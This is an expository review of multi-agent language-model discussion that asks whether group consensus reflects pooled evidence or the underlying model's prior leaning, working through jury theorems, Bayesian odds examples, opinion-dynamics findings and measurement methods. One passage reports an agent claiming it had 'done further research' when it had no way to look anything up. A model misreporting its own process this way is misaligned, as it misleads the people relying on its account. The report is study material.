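# Whether agreement among language-model agents reflects pooled evidence or the underlying model's own leaning

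## What it means for agents to agree, and what a model says alone

In a multi-agent discussion, several programs built on a language model work on one question by writing messages to each other. A language model produces text by drawing one fragment of a word after another from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. An agent here is one such run, with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. In the simplest design, all the agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, the text they receive at the start. One prompt may contain a particular fact, and another may give the agent a role to play or an opinion to defend. The model they all run on is the *underlying model*. Research papers often call it the "base model", but elsewhere that phrase means a model before the training that turns it into an assistant.

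*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A coordinating program sends the question to every agent, and each agent writes an answer with its reasoning. The coordinator shares these answers with the agents, who revise their own. This repeats until a stopping rule ends it, often after a fixed number of rounds. The coordinator then takes the answer with the most votes as the group's answer. In the paper's example, three agents continue a sequence of numbers. Two make arithmetic errors and answer 17, while the third recognises the primes and answers 13. After they share their reasoning, all three answer 13.

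That hopeful picture depends on an error that anyone can see once someone points it out. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a different sort of question. They divide the background of a contested case among agents that share one underlying model and assign each agent an initial answer of YES or NO. The agents talk for three rounds, and the *majority stance* is the answer that most of them hold at the end. If the group reaches *consensus*, with all or nearly all agents on one side, the agents may have combined their separate facts, or they may have drifted back to the answer that the underlying model would have given without discussion. The transcript can look much the same in both cases.

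### Why agreement looks like reliability

The mathematical case for trusting agreement goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a jury choosing between two verdicts by majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he assumed that every juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right about 65% of the time.

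Unanimity is even stronger evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the same reasoning to panels of AI systems. If each of K independent advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, all of them are right with probability p^K and all of them are wrong with probability q^K. A unanimous panel is then correct with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^K). For four advisers who are each right 60% of the time, this is about 0.84.

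The same logic supports a method that takes less compute and involves no discussion: ask one model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. In this report, that is called an *independent vote* because the answers come from separate runs with no communication between them. Condorcet's argument requires statistical independence, though, and answers from copies of one model fall far short of it.

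Votes can fail to be independent even when the voters do not influence each other, because a common cause can push them all the same way. Jurors who never speak to each other, for example, may have heard the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume that a lack of influence guarantees independence. In Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, votes depend on the truth only through a shared body of evidence. Copies of one language model have more in common than any jury, because the same training produced them all.

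Repeated sampling helps with random slips but not with a systematic tilt. If a model usually gets a sum right but occasionally drops a digit, a vote over twenty runs will remove most of the dropped digits. But suppose the model answers YES to a particular question in three runs out of four, and the truth is NO. Each run is then right with probability 0.25, and Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, so the probability that the majority is wrong approaches 1 as runs are added. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that thirty draws from one small model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent draws on estimation questions. Mixing models from different companies doesn't fully solve the problem, because different models also share many of their mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025).

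Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, describes two cases in which three analysts predict that a firm will default. In the first, one analyst has read the audited accounts, another has payment data from the banks, and the third has interviewed the suppliers. In the second, all three have read the same credit-rating report but present different arguments based on it. The number of predictions is the same in both cases. Under Bara's test, a further report should change anyone's confidence only if it adds information about the true answer beyond what the existing reports provide, however it is worded. Bara also proves that no rule based on the reports alone can in general distinguish the two cases. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a similar result for agents that all judge a question through one fixed internal representation, where no statistic of their outputs can separate a right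 consensus from a wrong one.

To tell whether agreement reflects pooled evidence or the underlying model's own leaning, we need to know what evidence each agent had and what the model would have answered without the other agents, not just how many agents agreed.

### What the model answers alone

The *prior leaning* is the underlying model's tendency towards one answer before it sees the evidence in the case. It comes from training and isn't necessarily a flaw. A model that leans towards "yes, the train will be late" may have correctly learned that trains are often late.

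A *direct answer* is what a single instance of the model gives when asked the question without any discussion. The answer depends on what the prompt contains. If the prompt contains the question and no facts about the case, the result is an *evidence-free answer*, which is the clearest measure of the model's prior leaning. If the prompt contains the question and every fact that the group's members hold between them, the result is a *full-evidence answer*.

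The two can differ, so it matters a great deal which one an experimenter compares the group with. Wan and colleagues refer to the model's "prior tendency", but they measure it with a prompt that includes the full description of the case, which makes it a full-evidence answer in the terms used here. A group that matches this answer may have followed the model's leaning, or it may have pooled its evidence well and reached the conclusion that the complete evidence supports. Match rate and Brier score, the standard measures of closeness to the model, have the same ambiguity when they are calculated against a full-evidence answer.

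*Evidence integration* means reaching the answer that the agents' separate pieces of evidence together support. Agents that quote each other's facts at length but vote as they would have without them have not integrated the evidence.

### Four facts and a leaning

To say what the evidence supports "when taken together" one needs a rule for combining facts, and the standard one is Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3:1 on YES mean that YES is three times as probable as NO, so its probability is 3/(3+1), or 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the theorem in a form that compares two rival hypotheses, which for a yes-or-no question comes to this:

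posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of fact 1 × likelihood ratio of fact 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio of a fact is the probability of finding that fact if the answer is YES, divided by the probability of finding it if the answer is NO. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds, and a ratio below 1 shifts them towards NO. The formula includes the prior odds once and multiplies them by the ratio for each fact, which is valid when the facts are independent of each other given the answer.

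In an invented example, four agents discuss whether a new factory will open by June. The underlying model, told nothing about this factory, leans YES at 3:1. Each agent knows one fact that the others do not: a permit is late, a machine is stuck in a port, a contractor has gone bankrupt, or a flood has closed the access road. Each fact is twice as likely to turn up if the factory will miss the date as if it will meet it, and the four facts are independent in the sense just given. Each fact therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and halves the odds of YES.

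| Facts taken into account | Odds YES:NO | Probability of YES | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3:1 | 0.75 | YES |
| One | 3:2 | 0.60 | YES |
| Two | 3:4 | 0.43 | NO |
| Three | 3:8 | 0.27 | NO |
| All four | 3:16 | 0.16 | NO |

Before the discussion starts, the second row describes every agent. Each has one reason for doubt, which is too weak to overcome the leaning, so it answers YES with a probability of 0.60. A vote at this point is unanimous for YES, and averaging the four probabilities also gives 0.60. Yet the probability of YES given all four facts is 0.16. The model answers YES without evidence but would answer NO if it had all four facts and weighed them correctly, and the group already has those facts among its members.

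If the agents talk and end on a unanimous YES, they have repeated the leaning. One cannot tell from this why it happened: perhaps nobody mentioned the facts, or perhaps everyone did and the agents gave them too little weight. If they end on NO, then at least one fact has travelled, because no agent could have justified NO from its own fact alone. With real models that inference needs some care, since an agent may also land on NO by chance or because its prompt assigned it that side. In the idealised case, though, a NO can only come from integration. (The set-up resembles what psychologists call a hidden profile, except that there each member's own facts point to the wrong option, whereas here each fact points the right way and is merely too weak alone.)

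An observer who saw the four YES votes and reasoned like Condorcet would take each agent's 60% confidence to mean that it is an independent witness who is right 60% of the time. The formula for unanimous panels then gives odds of (3/2)^4, or 81:16, and a probability of 0.84 for YES, when the correct figure is 0.16. The 16 accounts for the facts correctly. The error is in the 81, which is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, because every agent's opinion includes the same leaning and the observer has counted it four times, as if four agents had come to it separately.

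If each of the four facts had doubled the odds of YES, the full-evidence odds would have been 48:1 and both direct answers would have been YES. A unanimous YES from the group would then not have shown whether the agents had pooled the evidence or followed the model's own leaning. The group's answer can distinguish the two only when the facts should change the answer.

### Where the ideal stops

Multiplying ratios is only correct when each fact is counted once. Suppose all four agents in the factory example had read about the same late permit in different newspapers. Their four messages would each give a reason for delay, but they would all rest on one fact, so the right odds would be 3:2 and the group should answer YES. A group that multiplied all four ratios would wrongly answer NO, which is the right answer only when the messages report separate facts. Partial overlap is harder to handle,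 because two reports drawn from one source may each include something the other missed, so discarding one loses information. Such overlap occurs in the moral cases that Wan and colleagues use. Each case has 11.8 facts on average, spread over four sets of 5.9, so a typical fact appears in about two of the four sets.

The full-evidence answer is the model's reading of the evidence, and that reading can be wrong. Bara shows that reports derived from a fixed body of evidence cannot contain more information about the truth than that evidence does, so a group that only shares the facts it started with has no more information than a single reader of all the evidence. But a single reader may well use the evidence badly, and a discussion could in principle use it better, so a group that departs from the full-evidence answer is not necessarily wrong.

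Calling an answer wrong also assumes that the question has a correct one. The factory question does, because when June comes the factory will be either open or shut. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind results like Condorcet's. The Bayesian calculation needs it too, because a likelihood ratio compares how probable a fact is if the answer is YES with how probable it is if the answer is NO. Many questions put to groups of agents are not like the factory question. Wan and colleagues took their moral cases from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and deliberately kept those on which human judges disagreed. Two careful readers of such a case can accept every fact and still disagree about how much a broken promise matters. One can still check whether the facts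 affected the group's verdict at all, and whether that verdict matches the one the model gives when it reads the whole story alone, but neither comparison shows who behaved badly.

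## Three explanations of why agents agree

If the four agents in the factory example talk and all end on YES, nobody can tell from the vote alone why they agreed. Researchers have offered three explanations for such agreement. The *pooling* explanation is that agents learn from one another, so the group reaches the answer its combined evidence supports. The *leaning* explanation is that the agents are copies of one model and return to the answer that model would have given anyway. The *interaction* explanation is that agents go along with whichever side has more support, so the result depends on who happened to speak first and how many were listening. There is evidence for each explanation, though much of it comes from different kinds of question.

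### Discussion pools evidence

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which Du, Li and colleagues (2024) later published in peer-reviewed form, first set out the pooling explanation. Its agents followed the usual cycle of answering, sharing and revising, and most experiments used three copies of ChatGPT 3.5 and two rounds. The prompt told each copy to treat the others' answers as additional advice. In this scheme, each agent uses the others' answers as information, checking them for errors and using the parts that pass to improve its own answer.

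The results, in percentages of correct answers, are now mainly of historical interest:

| Task | One answer | One agent reviewing its own answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths problems | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Naming a valid chess move | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

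ChatGPT 3.5 had plenty of room to improve on such tasks. By 2025, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 98% of a sample from the same set of school problems on its own, in tests by Ruan and colleagues. Debate's lead over a vote on those problems was also only 4 points, and each figure had a margin of error of more than 3 points. Wan and colleagues note that later studies found debate's benefit depends on the prompts and on how the group's answers are combined.

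The paper's most striking evidence comes from questions that every agent first got wrong. Asked for 8 + 14×15 + 20 − 3×26, three agents answered 236, −214 and 210. After one exchange, all three gave the correct answer, 160. A vote on the first answers could not have produced 160, because no agent had proposed it.

An agent that tries again might also find the right sum. On arithmetic, the gains from self-review and voting add up to 13.1 points, close to debate's 14.8, so a second attempt plus a vote might explain most of debate's improvement. The exam questions are better evidence for pooling. Self-review lowered accuracy there by 6.2 points while debate raised it by 7.2, which suggests that seeing the other agents' answers helped.

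Du and colleagues also noticed that agents were hard to talk out of an answer that many copies of the model gave independently, but quick to abandon one on which the copies differed. Agents weighing evidence sensibly would behave this way, but the paper's own example is less reassuring. Two copies disagreed about whether a computer scientist was born in Spain or Cuba. The copy that had answered Spain switched to Cuba, saying it had done further research, although the procedure gave it no way to look anything up. Cuba was right, but Du and colleagues warn that agents can also converge on a wrong answer. They describe the agents as "agreeable", perhaps as a result of being trained to follow instructions, and report that prompts which made agents hold on to their answers longer led to a better final consensus.

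Ruan and colleagues formalized the hopeful view by assuming that an agent that reads a set of solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. They tested this by letting Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On exam questions, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, higher than DeepSeek-R1's 62% alone. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest, it rose from 3% to 54.4%, but DeepSeek-R1's own solutions were right 70% of the time, so the assumption must have failed on at least about 15% of the problems. DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed its answers after reading the weaker model's work, as one would hope if agents judge reasons by their quality.

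However, these were two different models of very unequal strength. Copies of one model can add less to each other's answers, but one copy can still point out another's chance error or pass on a fact that appears only in its own prompt. If the pooling explanation is right, discussion should therefore help most when the agents have different facts.

### The group returns to the model's leaning

All the agents in such a group share the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its responses. An agent's assigned opinion is a few sentences in its prompt. According to the leaning explanation, an agent starts with the opinion in its prompt but ends up with the one its weights favor.

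*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this using ChatGPT 3.5-generation models. The researchers staged political debates between agents with Republican and Democrat life stories, and added an agent whose only instruction was "You are an American" to represent the model's own view. The partisans drifted towards that agent's position whether or not it took part, so its arguments cannot have been the cause. Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate when they debated each other, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme. When the researchers retrained a model to hold different political views, agents with unchanged life stories drifted towards the new views. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) later estimated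 the influence of the model's default stance and of the other speaker separately, and found the default stance stronger in most of the six models tested.

Even a small pull in each message can add up over a discussion, because each agent reads text and writes new text from it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) isolated this process by passing a text along a chain of 50 rewrites, each by a fresh copy of the same model. They started from 20 different human texts and plotted a property of the final text, such as how positive it was, against the same property of the original. The slope of this plot is 1 if the rewrites preserve the property, and 0 if every chain ends at the same value whatever the starting text. They found that the chains were pulled towards common end points, more strongly when the instructions were loose ("take inspiration from this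 text") than when agents only had to rephrase.

Even a small pull toward the model's default compounds over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite closes a fifth of the remaining distance, about half the original distance is left after three rewrites and about a tenth after ten. Someone who examined only one rewrite might think the pull negligible.

Lost facts have a similar effect. Wan and colleagues found that agents drop facts as they respond to one another, and a dropped fact no longer contributes its ratio to the odds. In the factory example, a group that remembers only one of its four facts is back at 3:2 on YES. The group can return to the model's leaning without being stubborn or biased, because the leaning is most of what it has left.

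In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents answer a questionnaire on electric-car subsidies over 20 rounds, either with discussion or without hearing from anyone. They measured disagreement as the spread of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. With one-sentence personas, the spread among agents running on Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without discussion and to 0.16 with it. The agents evidently didn't need discussion to converge, which is what the leaning explanation predicts.

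With strongly committed personas, the result was different. Left alone, every agent in all five models tested stayed on its assigned side for the full 20 rounds. In discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended on the side where they had begun, while GPT-4.1 agents held their positions with or without company. A strong enough prompt can therefore outlast the model's leaning until other agents start talking. (The solitary agents also wrote no statements of their own, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hearing others from that of writing.)

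### The interaction decides

A group can reach unanimity even when it has no facts to pool and its model has no leaning. Tanaka (2026) studied this in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* using naming games, in which agents meet in pairs and gradually settle on a label for an object, though no label is correct. In runs with 24 GPT-4o agents and three possible labels, the group converged, and each label won in at least one run.

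Tanaka's explanation is that agents have graded beliefs but speak in definite words. Suppose a listener is evenly split between "Dog" and "Cat" and moves a fifth of the way towards whatever it hears. If an evenly split speaker says "Dog" by chance, the listener's probability for "Dog" rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The listener is then more likely to say "Dog" to the next agent, which takes that as evidence in turn, and agreement grows from the first speaker's chance choice. If agents could share their exact probabilities instead of a word, a group that began evenly split would stay evenly split.

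Group size affects the outcome. With eight agents and two labels, the winning label varied from run to run. With 800 agents, "Cat" won consistently, because chance events largely cancelled out and the model's slight preference determined the result. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) likewise found that above a certain group size, every run with a given model and pair of words ended the same way.

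Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applies equations from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to align, to agents that conform to a majority. Count each YES as +1 and each NO as −1, and let *m* be the average over the group. For a large group in which everyone sees everyone, the average in the next round is

*m*(next) = tanh(*c*·*m* + *b*)

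The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The numbers *c* and *b* are the agents' readiness to conform and their own preference for YES, each divided by the randomness of their answers. Below the critical value *c* = 1, the group roughly reflects its members' preferences, but above it even a tiny preference can grow into near-unanimity.

Suppose *b* is 0.05, so an agent under no social influence says YES 52.5% of the time. If *c* is 0.5, the group settles at about 55% YES. If *c* is 1.5, a group that starts evenly split settles at about 94% YES. If the same group starts with only 20% of agents on YES, it settles at about 8%, even though each agent alone leans slightly towards YES. Only the starting split differs between these last two cases. Okawa expects the change around the critical value to be gradual rather than sharp in groups of three to ten agents, which are typical of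 these systems.

The equation has no term for arguments, which makes it useful as a warning, since a transcript full of reasons might still follow it. The omission is also a weakness. A naming game has no facts to discover, so consensus there is little evidence of what agents would do with facts such as a late permit and a bankrupt contractor. Tanaka proposes the lottery as a baseline to rule out before crediting a group with collective intelligence.

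A group's accuracy also depends on who listens to whom. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) treats a group's estimate as a weighted average of the agents' independent first impressions. With equal weights, the variance of the estimate (its average squared error, if the impressions are unbiased) is inversely proportional to the group's size. If one agent ends up with half the weight, the variance cannot fall below a quarter of a single agent's, so even a thousand agents would be no more accurate than four with equal weights.

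### Averaging is not yet integration

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), five identical agents differed only in their starting stances. For most of the models tested, the agents' opinions largely followed a standard formula in which each agent mixes its first opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around it. Agents that move towards each other may therefore look as if they are weighing evidence when they are averaging opinions. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds the model's bias, a fixed opinion that agents are pulled towards wherever they started. An agent's next opinion is then a mixture of its neighbours' average, its own first opinion and the model's bias, with weights that sum to 1.

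The mixture has no term for facts. In the factory example, where every agent starts at 0.60, mixing first opinions with neighbours' opinions changes nothing, and adding the model's leaning of 0.75 can only raise the group's opinion. No choice of weights can produce the 0.16 that the four facts support, so a group that reaches 0.16 has done something other than average.

Averaging works when agents have separately estimated the same quantity from comparable evidence, but not when each has a different reason to move its estimate in the same direction, because those reasons should add up.

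All three explanations can be partly true, even of one conversation. One agent may reveal a fact that changes a second agent's mind, and a third may then switch because it is outnumbered, while their shared leaning affects how much weight they each give the fact. Two of the explanations apply to Tanaka's large groups, where interaction amplifies the model's slight preference. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own when an experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed.

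| What changes | Pooling | Leaning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts, so that together they support the other answer | The majority switches, even if no agent's own facts would justify it | The majority stays with the model's evidence-free answer | The majority switches only if the new facts change enough early votes |
| The starting opinions | The answer stays the same, perhaps after more rounds | The answer stays the same | The answer tends to follow the side that starts ahead |
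| The underlying model | The answer stays the same if both models can read the evidence well | The answer moves to the new model's leaning | Agents conform more or less readily, so consensus becomes more or less likely |
| The group size | More agents help if they bring new facts or catch different slips | The answer stays the same | Small groups vary from run to run, and large ones settle more predictably |

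## How to compare a group's majority with the model's direct answer

Testing these predictions takes two sets of answers to the same questions, one from the group and one from the model on its own. The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose a set of yes-or-no questions, with the facts that belong to each.
2. Ask one instance of the model each question outside any discussion, and record its direct answer.
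3. Divide the facts among agents that run on the same model, and let them talk for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Read each agent's last message and code its stance as YES or NO.
5. Check on each question whether the majority stance equals the direct answer, and average over the questions.

Wan and colleagues compared the group's majority with the model's direct answer on 710 moral cases and 1,044 news stories. Their direct prompt asks for an answer based on the full evidence and tells the model to output only YES or NO. The agents instead write whole paragraphs, and another model, GPT-5, decides which side each paragraph is on. Choices like these can raise or lower the measured agreement even if the agents' discussion is identical.

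### The direct question decides what a match means

In the factory example, the model answers YES when given no evidence and NO when given all four facts. The interpretation of a group's majority therefore depends on which of these answers the experimenter compares it with.

| | Compared with the evidence-free answer (YES) | Compared with the full-evidence answer (NO) |
|---|---|---|
| The group pools its facts and ends on NO | Miss | Match |
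| The group repeats the leaning and ends on YES | Match | Miss |

An experimenter who used only the full-evidence answer and treated every match as a sign of the model's leaning would be wrong about both groups.

Over many questions the error is harder to see, because the evidence often supports what the model would have said anyway. Suppose the model gives the same direct answer with and without the evidence on 80 of 100 questions. A group that pools perfectly will match the full-evidence answer on all 100, but a group that ignores every fact and repeats the model's leaning will still match it on 80. A match rate of 0.80 therefore doesn't show that the group used any evidence.

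Only the other 20 questions, where the two direct answers differ, can distinguish the two groups. Each question has two possible answers, so a group's answer always matches exactly one of the direct answers. The experimenter can therefore report a single number, the share of these questions on which the group matches the full-evidence answer. This share is 0 for the group that repeats the model's leaning and 1 for the group that pools the evidence.

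Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, show how to build questions on which pooling evidence matters. Their tasks are hidden profiles, in which the facts all agents share favour a wrong option. They generated 200 candidate tasks and tested each with GPT-4.1 agents before any discussion. They kept the 57 tasks on which agents with all the facts were right at least 80% of the time and agents with only their own facts were right at most 20% of the time.

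A filter of this kind applies only to the model the experimenter ran it on. When Li and colleagues gave all the facts to single agents running on 15 different models, accuracy ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%, so the full-evidence answer has to come from the model under test. Collecting the direct answers again after choosing the questions also helps, because some questions will have passed by luck, and the gap between their direct answers will shrink on the second try.

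In a hidden-profile task, an agent may pick the wrong option even though it read its own facts correctly. A group that settles on that option may have followed the evidence every agent was given rather than the model's leaning. The only way to distinguish the two is to have the model answer the question without any of the evidence.

### Match rate and Brier score

Let *y* be the direct answer to a question, with 1 for YES and 0 for NO, and let *p* be the share of agents who say YES after the last round. Wan and colleagues calculate two averages over all the questions:

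match rate = mean of I[(*p* ≥ 0.5) = *y*]

Brier score = mean of (*y* − *p*)²

The symbol I[…] is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so the match rate is the share of questions on which the majority agrees with the model. The Brier score also accounts for the size of the majority. If the model's direct answer is YES and three of four agents also answer YES, the question counts as a match and adds (1 − 0.75)², or about 0.06, to the sum used to calculate the Brier score. If the model's direct answer is NO and the agents' answers are unchanged, the question counts as a miss and adds (0 − 0.75)², or about 0.56.

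Because the rule uses ≥, an evenly split group counts as a YES. This can happen only with an even number of agents. If four agents each tossed a fair coin, they would split evenly in 6 cases out of 16 and count as a YES in 11 out of 16, or 69%. They would appear to match a model 69% of the time if it always said YES, but only 31% of the time if it always said NO, although they had no leaning. Reporting ties separately, or counting each as half a match, avoids the problem.

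The Brier score is usually used differently, to measure the accuracy of probability forecasts. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts, where *p* is the forecast probability of rain and *y* is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, uses it this way too, training a program to estimate the probability that each of several models' answers was correct and scoring the estimates against the true answers. A low score there means the estimates were accurate.

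Wan and colleagues score the group against the model's direct answer instead of the outcome. A low score means the group ended close to the model, whether or not the model was right. If all four factory agents say YES and the factory is still shut in June, they score 0 (the best possible) against the model's evidence-free answer but 1 (the worst possible) against the outcome.

In this version, *p* is the share of YES votes, not a probability, so it can be 1 even when every agent is barely convinced. Before the factory agents talk, for example, each gives YES a probability of 0.60, and all of them vote YES.

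### Four checks before reading the numbers

**Chance.** Suppose the model says YES on 40% of issues and the groups say YES on 30%. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, both would say YES on 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, of issues, and both would say NO on 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. They would match on 54% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) sets out for two lists of binary labels, measures how far the observed match rate has moved from chance towards perfect agreement:

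κ = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

A match rate of 0.70 gives a kappa of 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. On the conventional scale that *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses, this is "fair" agreement, one band below "moderate". In the same paper, two automatic labellers agreed on 52% of answers to a two-way choice but had a kappa of 0.00, which shows why the correction for chance is needed.

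Kappa does not correct for matches that occur because the group and the model are both usually right. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will match on 82% of them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that measures of similarity between models should allow for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. This correction needs an answer key, so it isn't available for contested moral cases.

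**Even splits.** A group that stays evenly split has *p* = 0.5 on every question and a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the model says. Scores near 0.25 are therefore weak evidence of closeness to the model. (Wan and colleagues' scores run from 0.18 to 0.29, on both sides of this mark.)

When every group is unanimous, *p* is always 0 or 1, so each match adds 0 to the sum and each miss adds 1. The Brier score then equals 1 minus the match rate and provides no further information. For example, seven matches in ten give a score of 0.30.

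If the same ten groups end with the same majorities, but at 3:1 instead of 4:0, the seven matches add 0.0625 each and the three misses add 0.5625 each, for an average of 0.21. The score improves because the groups are less unanimous, even though they agree with the model exactly as often as before. In general, if every group has the same majority share, the score is lowest when that share equals the match rate. A lower Brier score under one way of organising a discussion may therefore mean only that more dissenters were left at the end, so the match rate and the average size of the majority need to appear beside it.

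The model may give different answers to the same question. If it says YES 80% of the time, two separate answers will both be YES in 64% of cases and both be NO in 4%, so they will match only 68% of the time. Even a group that always ended on the model's favoured side would match a single sampled answer only 80% of the time. A match rate of 70% would therefore be low for a model that always gave the same answer, but close to the maximum for this one.

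People also don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes earlier work that built agents to imitate 1,052 Americans and scored each agent against how consistently the person it imitated answered the same questions twice. The equivalent for a model is to ask it every question many times and report how often its answers match.

Wan and colleagues instead collected each direct answer at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and at 0 the model always takes its most probable option. This makes the answer repeatable, but a model with a 51% chance of saying YES gives the same answer as one with a 99% chance. The agents in the discussions ran at 1.2, which adds a good deal of randomness, so the direct answers and the discussions sampled the model differently. *On the Credibility of Evaluating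 LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) makes the related point that a model's most probable response may not be typical of what it says.

The match rate is also more precise when it is measured on more questions. At a match rate of 0.70, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way with 100 questions and about 3 with 710.

### Comparison conditions

Even a carefully measured match rate only compares one discussion with one direct answer. To find out why the two agree, the experimenter needs to vary what the agents know and whether they can communicate. Seven conditions cover most of the possibilities. In the table, each factory agent weighs its own facts correctly.

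| Condition | What the model or the agents receive | Answer in the factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-free answer | The question alone | YES |
| Partial-evidence answer | The question and one agent's fact | YES |
| Full-evidence answer | The question and all four facts | NO |
| Independent vote | One fact for each agent, with no messages | YES, unanimously |
| Revision without messages | One fact for each agent, which rewrites its own answer every round | YES, if rewriting changes nothing |
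| Discussion | One fact for each agent, with messages | NO if the agents pool their facts, YES if they repeat the leaning |
| Discussion with the decisive facts reversed | One fact for each agent, now in favour of an opening by June, with messages | YES in either case |

The independent vote shows what answer the group could have reached by majority without discussion. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compares discussion with this kind of vote and separates out the cases where the first majority is wrong but the group still ends on the right answer. The factory group that moves from four YES votes to NO is one such case. If the independent vote already matches the full-evidence answer, reaching that answer can't be credited to the discussion.

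A vote on the agents' first answers is useful for this comparison only if the agents chose those answers themselves. Wan and colleagues assigned each agent a side, so a vote on the opening posts would mostly reflect the assigned sides. They would need a separate run in which agents had the same partial facts but were not told which side to take.

Having agents revise their answers without exchanging messages controls for the effect of writing several drafts. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that agents with weakly specified personas can drift even when they talk to nobody. An experimenter who looked only at discussions would attribute this drift to the other agents. Wan and colleagues ran the condition without messages, but they report how many facts the agents kept, not which answers the majorities finally reached, so it is unclear whether their agents would have moved towards the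 model's answer without discussion.

The most informative change is to reverse the decisive facts. In the factory example, the permit could arrive early, the machine could clear the port ahead of schedule, and so on, until the full evidence supports YES. Because the model already leans towards YES, a YES in this version means little by itself and should be compared with the group's answer to the original version. A group that uses the facts changes its answer from NO to YES, while a group that repeats the model's leaning answers YES both times.

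Such pairs also solve the problem of chance agreement. The full-evidence answer is NO in one version and YES in the other, so a group whose answer doesn't depend on the facts will match it in only one version. Its match rate over the pair is 0.50, whatever its leaning and however the experimenter counts ties. A rate reliably above 0.50 means that the facts affected the outcome. The experimenter first has to check that the model's own full-evidence answer changes with the facts. If the model's leaning is so strong that it answers YES to both versions even with all the evidence, the experimenter can't use that question to test the group.

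A change of answer when the facts are reversed does not prove that the agents pooled evidence. If one agent's fact is strong enough to decide the question, or if each agent's own fact is enough to change its vote, the majority may switch without any exchange of information. The independent vote therefore needs to be rerun with the reversed facts too. Pooling explains the results best when the answer after discussion follows the reversed facts but the independent vote does not, and the group's answer also differs from the answers its members gave when each had only part of the evidence.

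If the leaning explanation is right, discussion will end on the evidence-free answer in both versions. If agents who revise without exchanging messages also end on that answer, the messages were not needed to produce it. If only discussion ends there, the messages played some part, perhaps because the agents lost facts while replying to one another. The most informative case is a group that favours the full-evidence answer in its independent vote but moves back to the evidence-free answer after discussion.

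If the outcome depends on the interaction between agents, repeated runs with identical facts may end on different sides, and the majority may differ from the independent vote without being any closer to the full-evidence answer. Each condition needs several runs because one discussion per question cannot show this. A more direct test of the same explanation is to change how many agents start on each side and measure how much the final share on each side changes as a result.

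### Asking the model for its own opinion

All these comparisons assume that the model already has a leaning that the prompt reveals. But on contested questions, the model's answer can depend heavily on how the experimenter asks.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a reply of "yes" may reflect a verdict, a preference for the word "yes", or a preference for the option that the prompt prints first. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models in many equivalent forms, using 1.35 million calls. The basic method is to ask a model two opposite questions. In an invented example, a model says yes 80% of the time when asked "Is the author wrong?" but says no only 40% of the time when asked "Is the author in the right?" Both answers mean that the author is wrong, so their average, 60%, estimates the model's opinion, and the gap of 40 points comes from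 the form of the question.

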